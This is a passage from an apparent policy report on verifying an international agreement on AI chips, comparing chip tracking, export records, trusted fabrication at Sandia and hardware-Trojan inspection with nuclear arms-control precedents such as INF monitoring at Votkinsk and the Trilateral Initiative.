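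The Americans also brought CargoScan, an X-ray machine for railcars, to tell the two missiles apart. It measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. Engineers working at Sandia for the Air Force helped develop CargoScan. *Design and implementation of three-month intensive cargo inspection test* (Volberding, Reiter and Khan, 1995) describes a direct descendant that scanned cargo at the port of Tacoma, Washington.

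The Americans considered CargoScan critical, but they had to monitor the plant without it for about 21 months. They installed the X-ray source in January 1990 and declared it ready. In late February, Soviet officials objected to storing data on magnetic tape, to the operating procedures and to the X-ray safety arrangements. On 1 March they announced that a missile was leaving by rail, and refused to let the Americans scan it. Both sides agreed to leave the railcar in a building in the American compound, under constant observation, while their governments discussed the problem.

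On 9 March the plant's officials took the railcar away. The inspectors photographed the missile and had its canister opened, as the treaty entitled them to. Two more missiles left that day after a manual inspection but no scan. The American secretary of state, James Baker, protested to his Soviet counterpart. The Los Angeles Times (1990) described the protest as probably the highest-level complaint about the treaty up to then. Experts from both countries spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes to the procedures. CargoScan was working by the end of March, according to the Federation of American Scientists history.

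The host's objections therefore delayed use of the most informative instrument, but the inspections continued. Inspectors could still use a tape measure and a camera, and they had the right to open a canister. A data-centre agreement would need similar fallbacks, because a host that dislikes a device can always raise another technical question about it.

INF monitoring ended on 31 May 2001, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The Americans had also been monitoring the Votkinsk plant under START since 1995, and continued to do so. START did not allow X-ray images, but each SS-25 and SS-27 that left the plant carried a unique identifier, which the inspectors wrote down, so they had a list of individual missiles as well as a count.

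### Rehearsing the dismantlement of a warhead

A treaty that limited warheads themselves would require inspectors to track the warheads, which the Votkinsk system was designed to avoid. DeLand says inspectors would have to confirm that a declared item is a warhead, keep custody of it through storage and transport, confirm that the host has dismantled it, and account for the parts. Warheads are also kept in several kinds of container and launcher, sometimes near other radioactive items that interfere with measurements.

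In outline, a monitored dismantlement could run like this:

1. The inspector checks the tag and seal on the warhead's container, and an information barrier confirms what is inside.
2. The two sides search the empty dismantlement room, and the inspector seals every exit except one.
3. The host takes the container in and works behind closed doors, because the parts would reveal the warhead's design.
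4. The parts leave in new containers past radiation detectors at the door.
5. The inspector seals and tags the new containers, then searches the room again.

The detectors in the fourth step can confirm whether a container emits radiation and which way it is moving, according to *Portal Monitoring Considerations for Treaty Verification Applications* (2025), a report by Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and partners in South Korea and Australia. They are useful only if the parties have drawn the right perimeter and put the detectors at the right exits.

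The third step is the weakest. The warhead that the original tag identified no longer exists, so until the inspector has tagged the parts, the record depends entirely on the room being closed. A hidden cavity or a second door would break custody even if every seal were intact.

Several governments have rehearsed such procedures. Britain and Norway worked together for three years and held an exercise in Norway in June 2009, which the UK Government (2010) described in a report to the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The participants practised managed access, in which the host lets inspectors into a sensitive site but controls where they go and what they see. The report treats building trust between the two sides as part of the work, alongside solving the technical problems.

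In 2010 and 2011 Britain and the United States held an exercise that followed the dismantlement of a warhead from start to finish. Britain played the fictional Avalonia, which owned the warhead, and the United States played Tachonia, which sent the inspectors. Hauck and Russell (2016), in *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*, explain that the players first negotiated which radiation instruments and custody equipment to use, then negotiated a protocol for using them, and finally held the monitoring visit. This order is sensible because the host may refuse to admit a seal or detector it has not approved in advance, as the Americans had found at Votkinsk.

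The United States, Britain, Norway and Sweden held a larger exercise, LETTERPRESS, in 2017. It took place at Honington, a former Royal Air Force nuclear weapons base, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017). The four countries wanted a realistic, repeatable exercise in the kind of building a real inspection would use. They used stand-ins that resembled a treaty item without revealing anything about how to build one. Sandia offered them a choice of custody equipment in *An Overview of Chain of Custody Options for LETTERPRESS*.

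Benz, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation*, judged that the multinational inspection body had succeeded within the exercise, and that states with and without nuclear weapons could both contribute. This is encouraging for AI, where most members of an agreement would own few advanced chips and make none. But the four governments were on friendly terms and wanted the procedures to work, so the result is weaker evidence about how inspections would fare against a host that had spent years preparing to cheat. Inspectors in the exercises also never had to handle thousands of items a day.

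### From wafer to scrap

The tracking problem that arises when a warhead is dismantled occurs several times as a chip is made and installed. A factory makes dozens of chips on one silicon wafer and cuts them apart. Another company packages each chip with its memory, an assembler mounts the package on a board, and the board goes into a server. Each step splits or combines objects, so the record has to pass from the old objects to the new ones.

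The early steps in making AI chips happen in few places. According to notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of advanced AI logic chips, mostly with a process that only two or three plants are likely to support. Two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the chip. The notes suggest monitoring memory and logic chip production, then packaging, testing and server assembly. Inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices.

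That makes a chip plant similar to Votkinsk, except that chips are much easier to carry out unnoticed. Sandia designed its gate to detect 30-tonne motors, and the designers said the fence was not meant to catch people or small vehicles. An accelerator fits in a suitcase, so inspectors would have to search staff and parcels at the gate or, more practically, record each chip inside the plant as it comes off the test bench.

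The table sets out what an inspector could check at each stage.

| Stage | Identity an inspector could check | Where custody could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer | Wafer number and the chip's position on the wafer | The factory reports a good chip as a reject |
| Packaging and testing | A key fused into the chip, recorded at the final test | A chip skips the test and never enters the register |
| Board and server | The key, linked to the serial numbers of the board and server | Spare and faulty boards go uncounted |
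| Shipment | The seal on the crate, and the serial numbers on the packing list | A distributor splits the consignment |
| Installation | The key, read when the operator switches on the server | Crates sit in a warehouse, or leave it |
| Repair | The key if the chip still works, otherwise a physical fingerprint | The operator reports a working chip as dead |
| Resale | The key, read by seller and buyer | Neither of them reports the sale |
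| Destruction | The key or fingerprint, read just before shredding | The operator shreds a dummy with a copied label |

The weakest point in the chain of custody depends on who is cheating. A smuggler without a factory would probably exploit the resale market, because a used accelerator can pass through several owners and countries with no inspector nearby. A state with its own chip plant would do better to divert chips at the start of production, before they can be individually identified.

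A factory could hide working chips among its rejects, because every factory has rejects. If a third of the chips on its wafers fail, it has to make 7.5 million to get 5 million good ones, and it discards the other 2.5 million. If 1% of the discarded chips actually work, 25,000 usable chips drop out of the factory's records before they get serial numbers. Inspectors would have to count the rejects too, retest a sample and watch the factory destroy all the rejects.

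Memory deliveries provide an independent check on the number of accelerators declared. If each accelerator needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, 25,000 hidden accelerators need 200,000 stacks, and the memory makers' deliveries would exceed what the declared accelerators could have used. Nuclear inspectors similarly compare the material entering a plant with the material leaving it. The check works only if the memory makers are also inspected and count their own rejects accurately.

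### Serial numbers, keys and fingerprints

A serial number is the cheapest way to identify an item, and it was good enough for missiles under START, but it is easy to copy. Inspectors would easily notice two missiles with the same number, but two accelerators with the same number might be in different countries. If inspectors check a random 1% of the chips in each country, they have a one in 10,000 chance of checking both duplicates.

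A fused key is harder to copy. During testing, the maker permanently stores a secret key in the chip and enters the matching public key in a register. An inspector later sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the inspector checks the signature with the registered public key. The random number is new each time, so the host can't reuse an old answer, as with the software check in TRIS.

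Sandia was considering something similar in 1989. Its engineers wanted to bond a small integrated circuit to each missile, which would identify itself when an inspector's equipment sent it a signal, possibly through the wall of a canister. They listed two unsolved problems: someone might intercept the tag's secret, or remove the tag and attach it to an illegal missile. A key fused into a chip eases the second problem because the tag is part of the item. The first remains, and with chips, the manufacturer or its government might also have kept a copy of the keys.

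A cheating host could also move the accelerator to a secret site and leave a dummy in the rack that forwards the inspector's number to the real chip and returns its response. An inspector in the room can prevent this by disconnecting the network cables first. A remote inspector can instead measure the delay. Light covers 150 km and back in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within that time can be no more than 150 km away. This test could reveal that a chip had left the country, but not that it had moved to the building next door.

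A physical fingerprint could come from Sandia's reflective particles or from tiny manufacturing differences in the chip itself. Particles on the outside of the package have the advantage of still working when the chip is dead. But an accelerator normally sits under a cooling plate, so reading them means shutting down the server and taking it apart. It seems sensible to record both identities at the factory, use the key for routine checks, and save the fingerprint for repairs and destruction.

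### Missing chips in the books

If a register covers 5 million chips and 0.5% of them are not where it lists them, inspectors can't account for 25,000 chips. These would make a large cluster, filling about 347 racks of 72, costing $750 million at $30,000 each and drawing 30 megawatts at 1,200 watts each. For comparison, an American export rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that provide certain foreign companies with more computing power than that of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The figure of 750 is TechCrunch's conversion, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

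Most of the 25,000 chips might have innocent explanations, such as a mistyped number, a server scrapped without being reported, or a rack moved to another building. But the inspector can't know this without investigating, which would take one person about 14 years at an hour per chip.

The same error rate among the 700 missiles and bombers that New START allowed each side would leave three or four to explain, few enough for a small team to investigate each one. One missing accelerator is almost harmless, unlike a missing warhead, which could destroy a city, so an AI agreement can tolerate some missing chips. If the parties can accept at most 5,000 missing chips, the register may be wrong about only 0.1% of its 5 million. If each chip also changes hands eight times, and a single mistake is enough to lose it, only one handover in 8,000 can go wrong.

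Errors also spoil random sampling. With perfect records, a random sample of about 3,000 entries would give an inspector a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of 5,000 chips. If 0.5% of the entries are wrong for innocent reasons, the same sample would turn up about 15 missing chips even in a country that had diverted none. The inspector now has to distinguish an honest missing rate *p*₀ of 0.5% from a dishonest rate *p*₁ of 0.6%. For a 5% risk of a false accusation and a 5% risk of missing the diversion, the sample has to be about

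*n* ≈ [1.645 × (√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

which comes to roughly 59,000 chips, about 20 times as many. Even this assumes that the inspector knows the honest rate. A host that planned to cheat could keep careless records for a few years beforehand, so that the inspector came to expect a high one.

Unlike missiles, chips can respond to electronic queries. If every accelerator in the register had to sign a random number once a month, a computer could check all 5 million without sampling. The remaining uncertainty would mostly concern chips that don't respond because they are broken, switched off or in transit. At the failure rate of one in 50 a year used earlier for repairs, 100,000 chips would break every year, four times the number missing in the example. Inspectors would need to see the broken chips, or at least a random sample, before the host disposed of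 them.

They could also look for the missing chips directly. Ansari notes that remote infrared imaging can detect undeclared data centres by their heat. A single 30-megawatt site would be a plausible target. If the host divided the chips among 33 sites of about 750 each, the accelerators at each site would need only 0.9 megawatts, and their heat would be much harder to distinguish from that of ordinary industry.

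### Chips made before tracking began

None of this covers chips already in use, including the nearly four million that Nvidia is thought to have shipped in 2023. The INF Treaty had a similar problem with existing missiles. It began with baseline inspections, for which the United States trained 20 teams, according to the Federation of American Scientists history.

The equivalent for chips would be a registration period. Owners would declare their chips, inspectors would check samples, and the register's staff would compare the totals with the manufacturers' sales records. If owners failed to register even 5% of the 2023 shipments, 200,000 chips would be missing from the register, eight times as many as in the accounting example. Sales records would identify the first buyer of many of these chips but would be much less useful for chips that had been resold.

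The problem of unregistered chips should shrink as old chips wear out and newer ones overtake them. For this reason, the draft treaty's notes recommend stricter controls on the sale of chipmaking equipment than on the sale of chips. But if an agreement slowed the development of new chips, old ones, including any hidden stock, would stay competitive for longer. Unregistered chips would also matter most in the first years, when the parties had the least reason to trust each other.

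The notes suggest banning the manufacture of new AI chips if smuggling and production prove impossible to monitor. A ban would remove the need to track new chips, but the world would lose any benefits from them. Inspectors would still have to visit chip plants to check that they weren't making AI chips.

### Records under American export rules

The nearest thing to a custody record for AI chips today comes from US export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote and administers to keep advanced chips away from China and certain other countries. The controls cover only part of a chip's life, but they require companies to keep and submit information that an inspector could use.

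At the wafer and packaging stages, the records mainly concern the chip's designer and capabilities. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks for chip factories and packaging companies. BIS tightened these checks in November 2026 with the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A factory or packager now needs a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if BIS's rules don't class the designer as approved or authorised, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

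The new rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. US-headquartered companies can receive chips there without a licence, but the exporter must send BIS a monthly report. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the report's contents: the parties and their ultimate parent companies, the final destination and any further users, the export category, the product name and stock code, the computing power, the quantity and the date.

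That is enough to count chips but not to identify them. The list does not include serial numbers, and a stock code is the same for every unit of a product. If an exporter reports 1,000 accelerators delivered to Malaysia, an inspector who later finds 1,000 of the same model there can't tell whether they are the same ones. An owner could send the originals to China and replace them with units from elsewhere. Adding a column of serial numbers would take little effort, and BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

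Unusually, the rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre starts providing more than the threshold amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips and requires a new authorisation. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers that ship without a licence must tell the recipient about this rule in writing. They must also obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers. If the data centre won't provide it, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use.

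These duties may not all survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and that it backed a bill to extend its authority, which Congress has not passed. The records on physical shipments look safer because they depend on BIS's established power over exports.

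Even if the whole rule stands, it depends on what companies report. Before the rule came out, Ansari observed that export controls assume somebody can verify where chips go and who uses them after the sale, but don't provide the means to do so. A plan in Malaysia may help a little. According to The Vanguard USA, the country's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their imports of graphics processors and their power use. An official could compare the two figures. If a data centre has imported 10,000 accelerators of 1,200 watts each but draws only 3 megawatts, it can't be running more than a quarter of them at full power, and the official could ask to see the rest.

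## Chip fabrication at Sandia and its counterparts

Several devices proposed for checking AI hardware need their own chips. A network tap, for example, needs one to compute hashes, and a chip with a secret key could sign records of an accelerator's work. If the accelerator's designer supplies the chip, the inspector has to trust that company. A government laboratory could supply it instead, and Sandia has been making chips for more than three decades.

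### Sandia's factory

Sandia makes its chips in Albuquerque at the Microsystems Engineering, Science and Applications (MESA) complex, which covers about 400,000 square feet. MESA mainly serves the nuclear stockpile, whose electronics must survive intense radiation. According to Sandia Lab News' *Pioneering trusted microelectronics for national security* (2025), the commercial sector can't make these parts because the security requirements are strict and the volumes low.

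*Sandia National Laboratories Microsystems Capabilities* (McCormick, 2020) lists about 300,000 parts across 44 products, an average of roughly 6,800 each, but does not give the period covered. More than 650 people worked at Sandia's MESA complex, which has one factory for silicon chips and another for chips made from materials such as gallium arsenide.

Sandia's main silicon process has features of 350 nanometres (nm), a size that commercial manufacturers introduced in the mid-1990s. Sandia keeps it because larger transistors tolerate higher voltages and match one another more closely, which helps circuits that handle continuous signals, and because they can be more robust against heat, shock and radiation, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Complementary Metal-Oxide Semiconductor (CMOS) 7 Radiation-Hardened Technology* (2023).

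In *radiation hardened CMOS production*, an interview by the chip industry trade association SEMI, Sandia's Michael Holmes says the silicon factory moved from 6-inch to 8-inch wafers to make tools and spare parts easier to get. Engineers had to retune hundreds of interrelated settings just to make the same chips as before. Sandia planned the change for six years, began it in August 2018 and scheduled the return to production for July 2021. It was also developing a 180 nm process. The change was scheduled to take about nine years from first plans to production, so Sandia probably couldn't expand quickly to meet the needs of a treaty.

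The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, has accredited Sandia as a Category 1A trusted supplier. The accreditation covers the design, manufacture, packaging and testing of secret and unclassified chips, according to Sandia's *Rad-Hard Electronics and Trusted Services*. Customers who need only a few chips can share a wafer with other designs and split the cost of the masks, the stencils used to print circuits onto silicon. Sandia's engineers also design chips with features as small as 7 nm for outside factories to make.

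MESA also combines chiplets, small chips that sit in one package and work together like one large chip. Sandia Lab News' *Sandia to help propel US semiconductor manufacturing* (2025) reports that MESA already makes such assemblies for the stockpile and for nonproliferation. McCormick's slides describe a related three-year research project with a $9 million budget. Its design pairs a slow, trusted processor from a government factory with a faster processor based on commercial technology, and the trusted processor acts as the "master".

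### The National Semiconductor Technology Center

In 2025 Sandia became the first national laboratory to join the National Semiconductor Technology Center, which the government had created to support American chip research. Sandia planned to open some of its facilities to other members and to learn from a fast-moving industry. Natcast, the non-profit company that ran the centre, had registered 200 companies and universities as members and was planning a factory for prototypes.

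In August 2025 the Department of Commerce declared its agreement with Natcast, worth up to $7.4 billion, void, arguing that the previous administration had set up the company illegally. Natcast dismissed all its staff and closed the next month. GAO, which audits for Congress, reports in *Semiconductors* (2026) that Commerce published a new charter in April 2026. Under the charter, Commerce will run the centre itself, with the Energy Department as a member. But in May Commerce officials said they had not yet contacted the Energy Department, and GAO found that the plans lacked detail.

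This is a loss for verification as well as for Sandia. The law that created the centre lists four areas of research for it to emphasise, one of which is measurement for chip security and for checking supply chains. Inspectors of AI hardware would need these methods.

### Lincoln Laboratory and CEA-Leti

MIT Lincoln Laboratory in Massachusetts does for the Defense Department some of what Sandia does for the Energy Department. Both are federally funded research and development centres, which contractors run for the government. Lincoln has transferred one of its chip processes to SkyWater, a commercial manufacturer with Pentagon accreditation. I-Connect007's *Lincoln Lab Transfers Integrated Circuit Process to Industry* links the transfer to a Pentagon investment of up to $170 million in SkyWater, which already had a 90 nm production line for radiation-tolerant chips. This division of labour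 would suit a treaty better than Sandia's, because the laboratory develops the process and leaves production to a commercial manufacturer.

CEA-Leti in Grenoble is the electronics research institute of the CEA, the body that designs France's warheads. Like Lincoln Laboratory, it develops manufacturing methods that companies then use. Neither runs a factory for large-scale production.

### Why they could not make an AI accelerator

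Sandia sells a partly prefabricated chip called Eiger, which customers adapt to their own purposes. It has 276,000 logic gates, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Fabrication, Testing and Validation Capabilities*. At four transistors per gate, that is about 1.1 million transistors, not counting its memory. Nvidia's H100, no longer the company's newest accelerator, has about 80 billion. Matching that number would take more than 70,000 Eigers, and the signals between them would be far too slow.

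Newer equipment at one of these laboratories would not close the gap, since only a few companies can mass-produce such advanced chips or the high-bandwidth memory they need. Gaudioso (2024) told Congress in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* that Sandia works with companies such as Cerebras, Intel and Nvidia on computing hardware. A laboratory that wants to help with verification therefore has to add something to commercial accelerators, or build devices that monitor them from outside.

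### The guarantee processor

The most ambitious addition is the guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne propose putting beside each accelerator, inside a protective enclosure. It would work as follows:

1. It collects data on what the accelerator is doing, such as the contents of its memory, its network traffic and its power use.
2. It checks these against an agreed rule, for example a limit on the computation that goes into training a model.
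3. If the accelerator has kept to the rule, the processor signs a certificate, which the owner can show to an inspector. The model and data stay on the machine.
4. In a stricter version, the processor can also stop the accelerator from breaking a rule.
5. It accepts new rules only if the parties named in advance have approved them.

It also needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers, and protection against attackers who disturb its power supply at a critical moment to make it skip a security check.

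Petrie and Aarne consider several places to put the processor. A future accelerator could include it as a chiplet. For existing hardware, the easiest option is to put it on a card in a spare slot, from which it could read the accelerator's memory. But a sophisticated host might falsify the data as they pass through other components. The processor could instead replace the network card, which handles everything an accelerator exchanges with the wider network. Petrie and Aarne favour a version in which all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through the processor, because the inspector would then not have to trust data the accelerator reports about its work. Amazon already fits its own network cards to Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks, so the swap is practical.

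Petrie and Aarne would ideally like the guarantee processor to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip. If the whole chip performs 2,000 trillion operations a second, one unit performs about 10 trillion. To match that, a 350 nm processor running at 100 million clock cycles a second would have to do about 100,000 operations per cycle. An Eiger would have fewer than three gates for each operation, while a single multiplication takes hundreds.

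Sandia therefore couldn't make the full guarantee processor in its own factory, although it could design one for an outside manufacturer. It could also split the job, as McCormick's slides suggest, between a fast commercial chiplet that repeats the accelerator's calculations and a slow trusted one that holds the keys and signs the certificates. The fast chiplet could report false results for the trusted one to sign, so the trusted chiplet could recheck random calculations. If 1% of the results were false, about 300 checks would have a 95% chance of catching one, and even a slow processor could do that in well under a second. But this works only if the trusted chiplet can fetch the original numbers without going through the fast one.

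### Simpler chips

A separate security chip is much easier to make. It only has to store a secret key and sign the random number that an inspector sends, as in the identity check described for tracking accelerators. A small processor with circuits for digital signatures takes tens of thousands of gates, so it would fit on an Eiger, and speed hardly matters. However, the chip proves only its own identity. A host could move it to another board and ship the accelerator elsewhere, unless an enclosure held the two together.

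A network monitor falls between these two in difficulty. Petrie and Aarne note that a modern network card can handle 800 billion bits a second. A simple circuit for the common hash function SHA-256 takes 64 clock cycles to process 512 bits, or 8 bits per cycle. At 100 million cycles a second, it handles 0.8 billion bits a second, so keeping up with the card would take 1,000 of these circuits. If each needs 15,000 gates, an Eiger has room for 18.

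A 350 nm chip therefore can't monitor the fast links between accelerators. It could monitor a deliberately slow link, like the one Scher and Thiergart want between groups of chips, because two hashing circuits would be enough for a billion bits a second. An agreement that restricted the wiring could use far less advanced monitoring chips than one that let the host connect everything at full speed.

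### Prototypes and millions

One security chip for each of the nearly four million processors that Nvidia is thought to have shipped in 2023 would come to more than 13 times the 300,000 parts in McCormick's count, all of a single design. The number of wafers is less daunting. For a round wafer of diameter *d* and chips of area *S*, a standard approximation is

chips per wafer ≈ π*d*²/(4*S*) − π*d*/√(2*S*)

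where the second term allows for incomplete chips at the edge. An 8-inch wafer is 200 mm across. If a chip measures 50 square millimetres, the wafer holds about 565, and if 80% of them work, it yields 452. The table shows how many wafers different schemes would need.

| One security chip for each | Chips | Wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator shipped in 2023 | 4,000,000 | 8,850 |
| Server of eight accelerators | 500,000 | 1,106 |
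| Rack of 72 accelerators | 55,556 | 123 |
| Server in one data centre with 100,000 accelerators | 12,500 | 28 |

For comparison, the 300,000 parts would have fitted on about 660 wafers if they had all been this size. MESA could therefore plausibly supply a trial at one data centre, or even a chip for every rack in the world. A chip for every accelerator seems beyond its capacity, especially as the weapons programme would have priority at the factory. Large commercial factories process tens of thousands of wafers a month, so 8,850 would be a modest order for one of them. Every chip also needs packaging, testing and a key, and these steps would be harder to scale up for a laboratory used to making many different products in small numbers.

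Sandia's natural role is to design the chip, make the first few thousand, find the faults, and then hand the design to a manufacturer, as Lincoln Laboratory did with SkyWater.

### A chip that Washington trusts

A Category 1A accreditation assures the US government, but not the Chinese government, that nobody tampered with a chip during fabrication. If a Sandia chip monitored an American data centre, Chinese inspectors would suspect it of hiding American violations. If the same chip were in a Chinese data centre, the Chinese government would suspect it of copying Chinese models. The US government would have the same two suspicions about a chip from China's own weapons laboratory.

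China would hardly trust chips from Lincoln or CEA-Leti more than chips from Sandia, because Lincoln works for the Pentagon and CEA-Leti belongs to the same organization as the designers of nuclear warheads for France, an American ally. Chinese inspectors also could not easily watch Sandia make the chips, because the complex produces secret ones too. They would have to rely on evidence from the finished chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly selected chips.

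### Taking a chip apart

Engineers call a malicious change to a chip's circuits a hardware Trojan. To look for one, they polish or etch away the chip's layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. Software then compares the images with the design file, and people examine the mismatches. Most designs consist of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple function, so the software can check whether every cell looks as it should.

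The process destroys the chip, and some layers are much harder to photograph than others. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer, which joins the transistors to the wiring, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer. X-ray methods leave the chip intact, but they either need a particle accelerator or can't show enough detail.

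*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2022), which appeared at a security conference in 2023, describes the best-known public test. One team swapped a few cells in the designs of four chips, with features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. The other team tried to find the differences between the designs and the manufactured chips. It found every change in the three older chips but missed some in the 28 nm chip, which also produced most of the false alarms. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, suggested in Innovations Report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* that machine learning could probably find the missed changes.

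That left open whether the images were too poor or the cells too similar. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same images to find out. They compared cells by their vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots. To remove noise, they combined 50 images of each type of cell. They then took pairs of cells with the same width but different functions, overlaid their via patterns and calculated the share of vias that matched. A share of 1 means that the method can't tell the two cells apart.

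| Feature size | Average score | Pairs scoring 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 |

With this method, Dorschel and colleagues found all the changes in the original test, including those in the 28 nm chip, and had fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. So Becker was right that better software would help. But the original team had not swapped the most similar cells. Many of the closest pairs perform opposite functions, so a cheat could swap one for the other and reverse a signal without the change showing in these images. Dorschel and colleagues showed in the design of a small processor that a handful of such swaps could disable an important security check, but they did not manufacture the altered chip.

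The trend with feature size is not perfectly smooth, since the 65 nm chip had no identical pairs and the 90 nm chip had one. The choice of cells evidently matters as well as their size, so the parties to a treaty could look for confusable cells in advance and leave them out of a treaty chip. Dorschel and colleagues expect this to have little effect on the chip's size or speed.

The study may still be too reassuring for inspectors, because it assumes an honest design and a cheat, such as an employee with access to the files, who can only swap one standard cell for another. A government that owned the factory could do far more, such as change the chemical treatment of the silicon, which alters how a transistor behaves but not its shape. Special imaging can show such changes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be expensive and difficult across a whole chip.

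### Why large features help

Chips made with an older process are quicker to inspect. If an image needs ten pixels across the smallest feature and the microscope records 10 million pixels a second, imaging one layer of a 50-square-millimetre chip takes a little over an hour at 350 nm but more than seven days at 28 nm. The 28 nm chip can also hold about 156 times as many circuits in which to hide a change.

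Small errors in the images also matter less on chips with larger features. Dorschel and colleagues treat two vias as matching if they are within half the minimum feature spacing. Using the nominal feature size as the spacing gives a tolerance of 175 nm on a 350 nm chip and 14 nm on a 28 nm chip. A 20 nm error in joining two images is therefore harmless on the older chip but prevents vias from matching on the newer one.

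A factory that alters its masks alters every chip it prints with them, so a few teardowns would expose the change. A factory cheating more carefully would use a second set of masks for only a few wafers. If only 0.1% of the chips are altered, the inspector needs a sample of about 3,000, as when checking AI workloads. Imaging ten layers of each chip would take one microscope about four years at 350 nm and about 600 years at 28 nm.

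Sandia says that the regular structure of its Eiger chips also makes them easier to verify. Every chip has the same repeating grid, and each customer changes only the vias between the layers of wiring. Petrie and Aarne see a similar advantage in chips that the buyer configures after manufacture. The manufacturer doesn't know which part of such a chip will do what, and the buyer can rearrange the circuit without changing its function, so a Trojan aimed at a particular spot would probably miss.

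The full guarantee processor can't take much advantage of large features because it needs the speed of a modern process, so Petrie and Aarne suggest using processors from several manufacturers. Three processors would run the same instructions, and the system would accept a result if at least two agreed on it. The United States could choose one manufacturer, China another, and the two countries together a third. This would be easy to arrange for a simple security chip, since China and many other countries have factories that can produce 350 nm chips.

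A majority vote prevents one altered chip from issuing a false certificate, but it doesn't protect the host's secrets. All three chips would read the same data, so one altered chip could leak it. The host would therefore still want to take apart samples of any chip it had not made.

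## Verification equipment developed jointly by several states

A government that did not make a monitoring chip will want to take it apart. It would have less reason to suspect the equipment if its own engineers had helped design it. Nuclear laboratories have tried joint development between rivals, between allies and in larger groups. The best-documented results are two working information barriers, one from Russia and the United States and one from Britain and Norway. Inspectors have never used either under a treaty.

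### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked out how the agency could monitor plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project throughout, describes the work in *The Trilateral Initiative*. In 1993 the United States had put 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2 tonnes of plutonium under IAEA monitoring, but could withdraw them at any time. The new arrangement would be permanent and would cover material that still had its secret shape or composition.

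The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others build weapons, so even IAEA inspectors were not allowed to learn anything about warhead design. The working group looked for an instrument that could not detect anything secret and could therefore measure the material without restrictions, but none existed. The group settled for three attribute tests behind an information barrier: whether an item contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapon-grade, and whether its mass exceeds an agreed amount.

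The parties reached agreement partly because they set a modest aim. They decided to accept secret objects without asking whether these had come from warheads, rather than try to prove that each item was a warhead or part of one, or follow warheads from the moment they came off their missiles. This avoided the hardest problem, which the parties to a treaty limiting warheads would have to address.

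The group also had to decide how much missing material would matter. It treated a loss of about 1% of the monitored stock as a possible sign of strategic change and planned its sampling around that figure, although the governments never formally adopted it. In a separate agreement in 2000, each country promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium. One per cent of that is 340 kg, or 170 of the two-kilogram balls into which Russia wanted to melt its warhead cores. An AI agreement would need a similar threshold for missing accelerators, and the parties may find it just as awkward to adopt one formally.

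By November 2001 Russia and the United States were close to settling a model agreement and had more or less agreed on arrangements for one storage site each, at Mayak and Savannah River. But the new Bush and Putin administrations cared less about the project than their predecessors had, and the plutonium agreement of 2000 had drawn attention away from it. The two sides also disagreed about whether to submit whole warhead cores, which the Americans wanted to do and the Russians did not. In September 2002 they declared the work a success and ended it. Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the model agreement could still serve as a basis for new ones.

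The working group said in its final report that it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification. That seems too optimistic, because the group had not settled how the agency would authenticate the equipment. If the IAEA built it, a state might need 18 months to review it. The group preferred that the states build several copies, with the IAEA taking one away to examine and sealing the rest. It also left open what would happen to the remaining copies if one failed the test.

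### The AVNG

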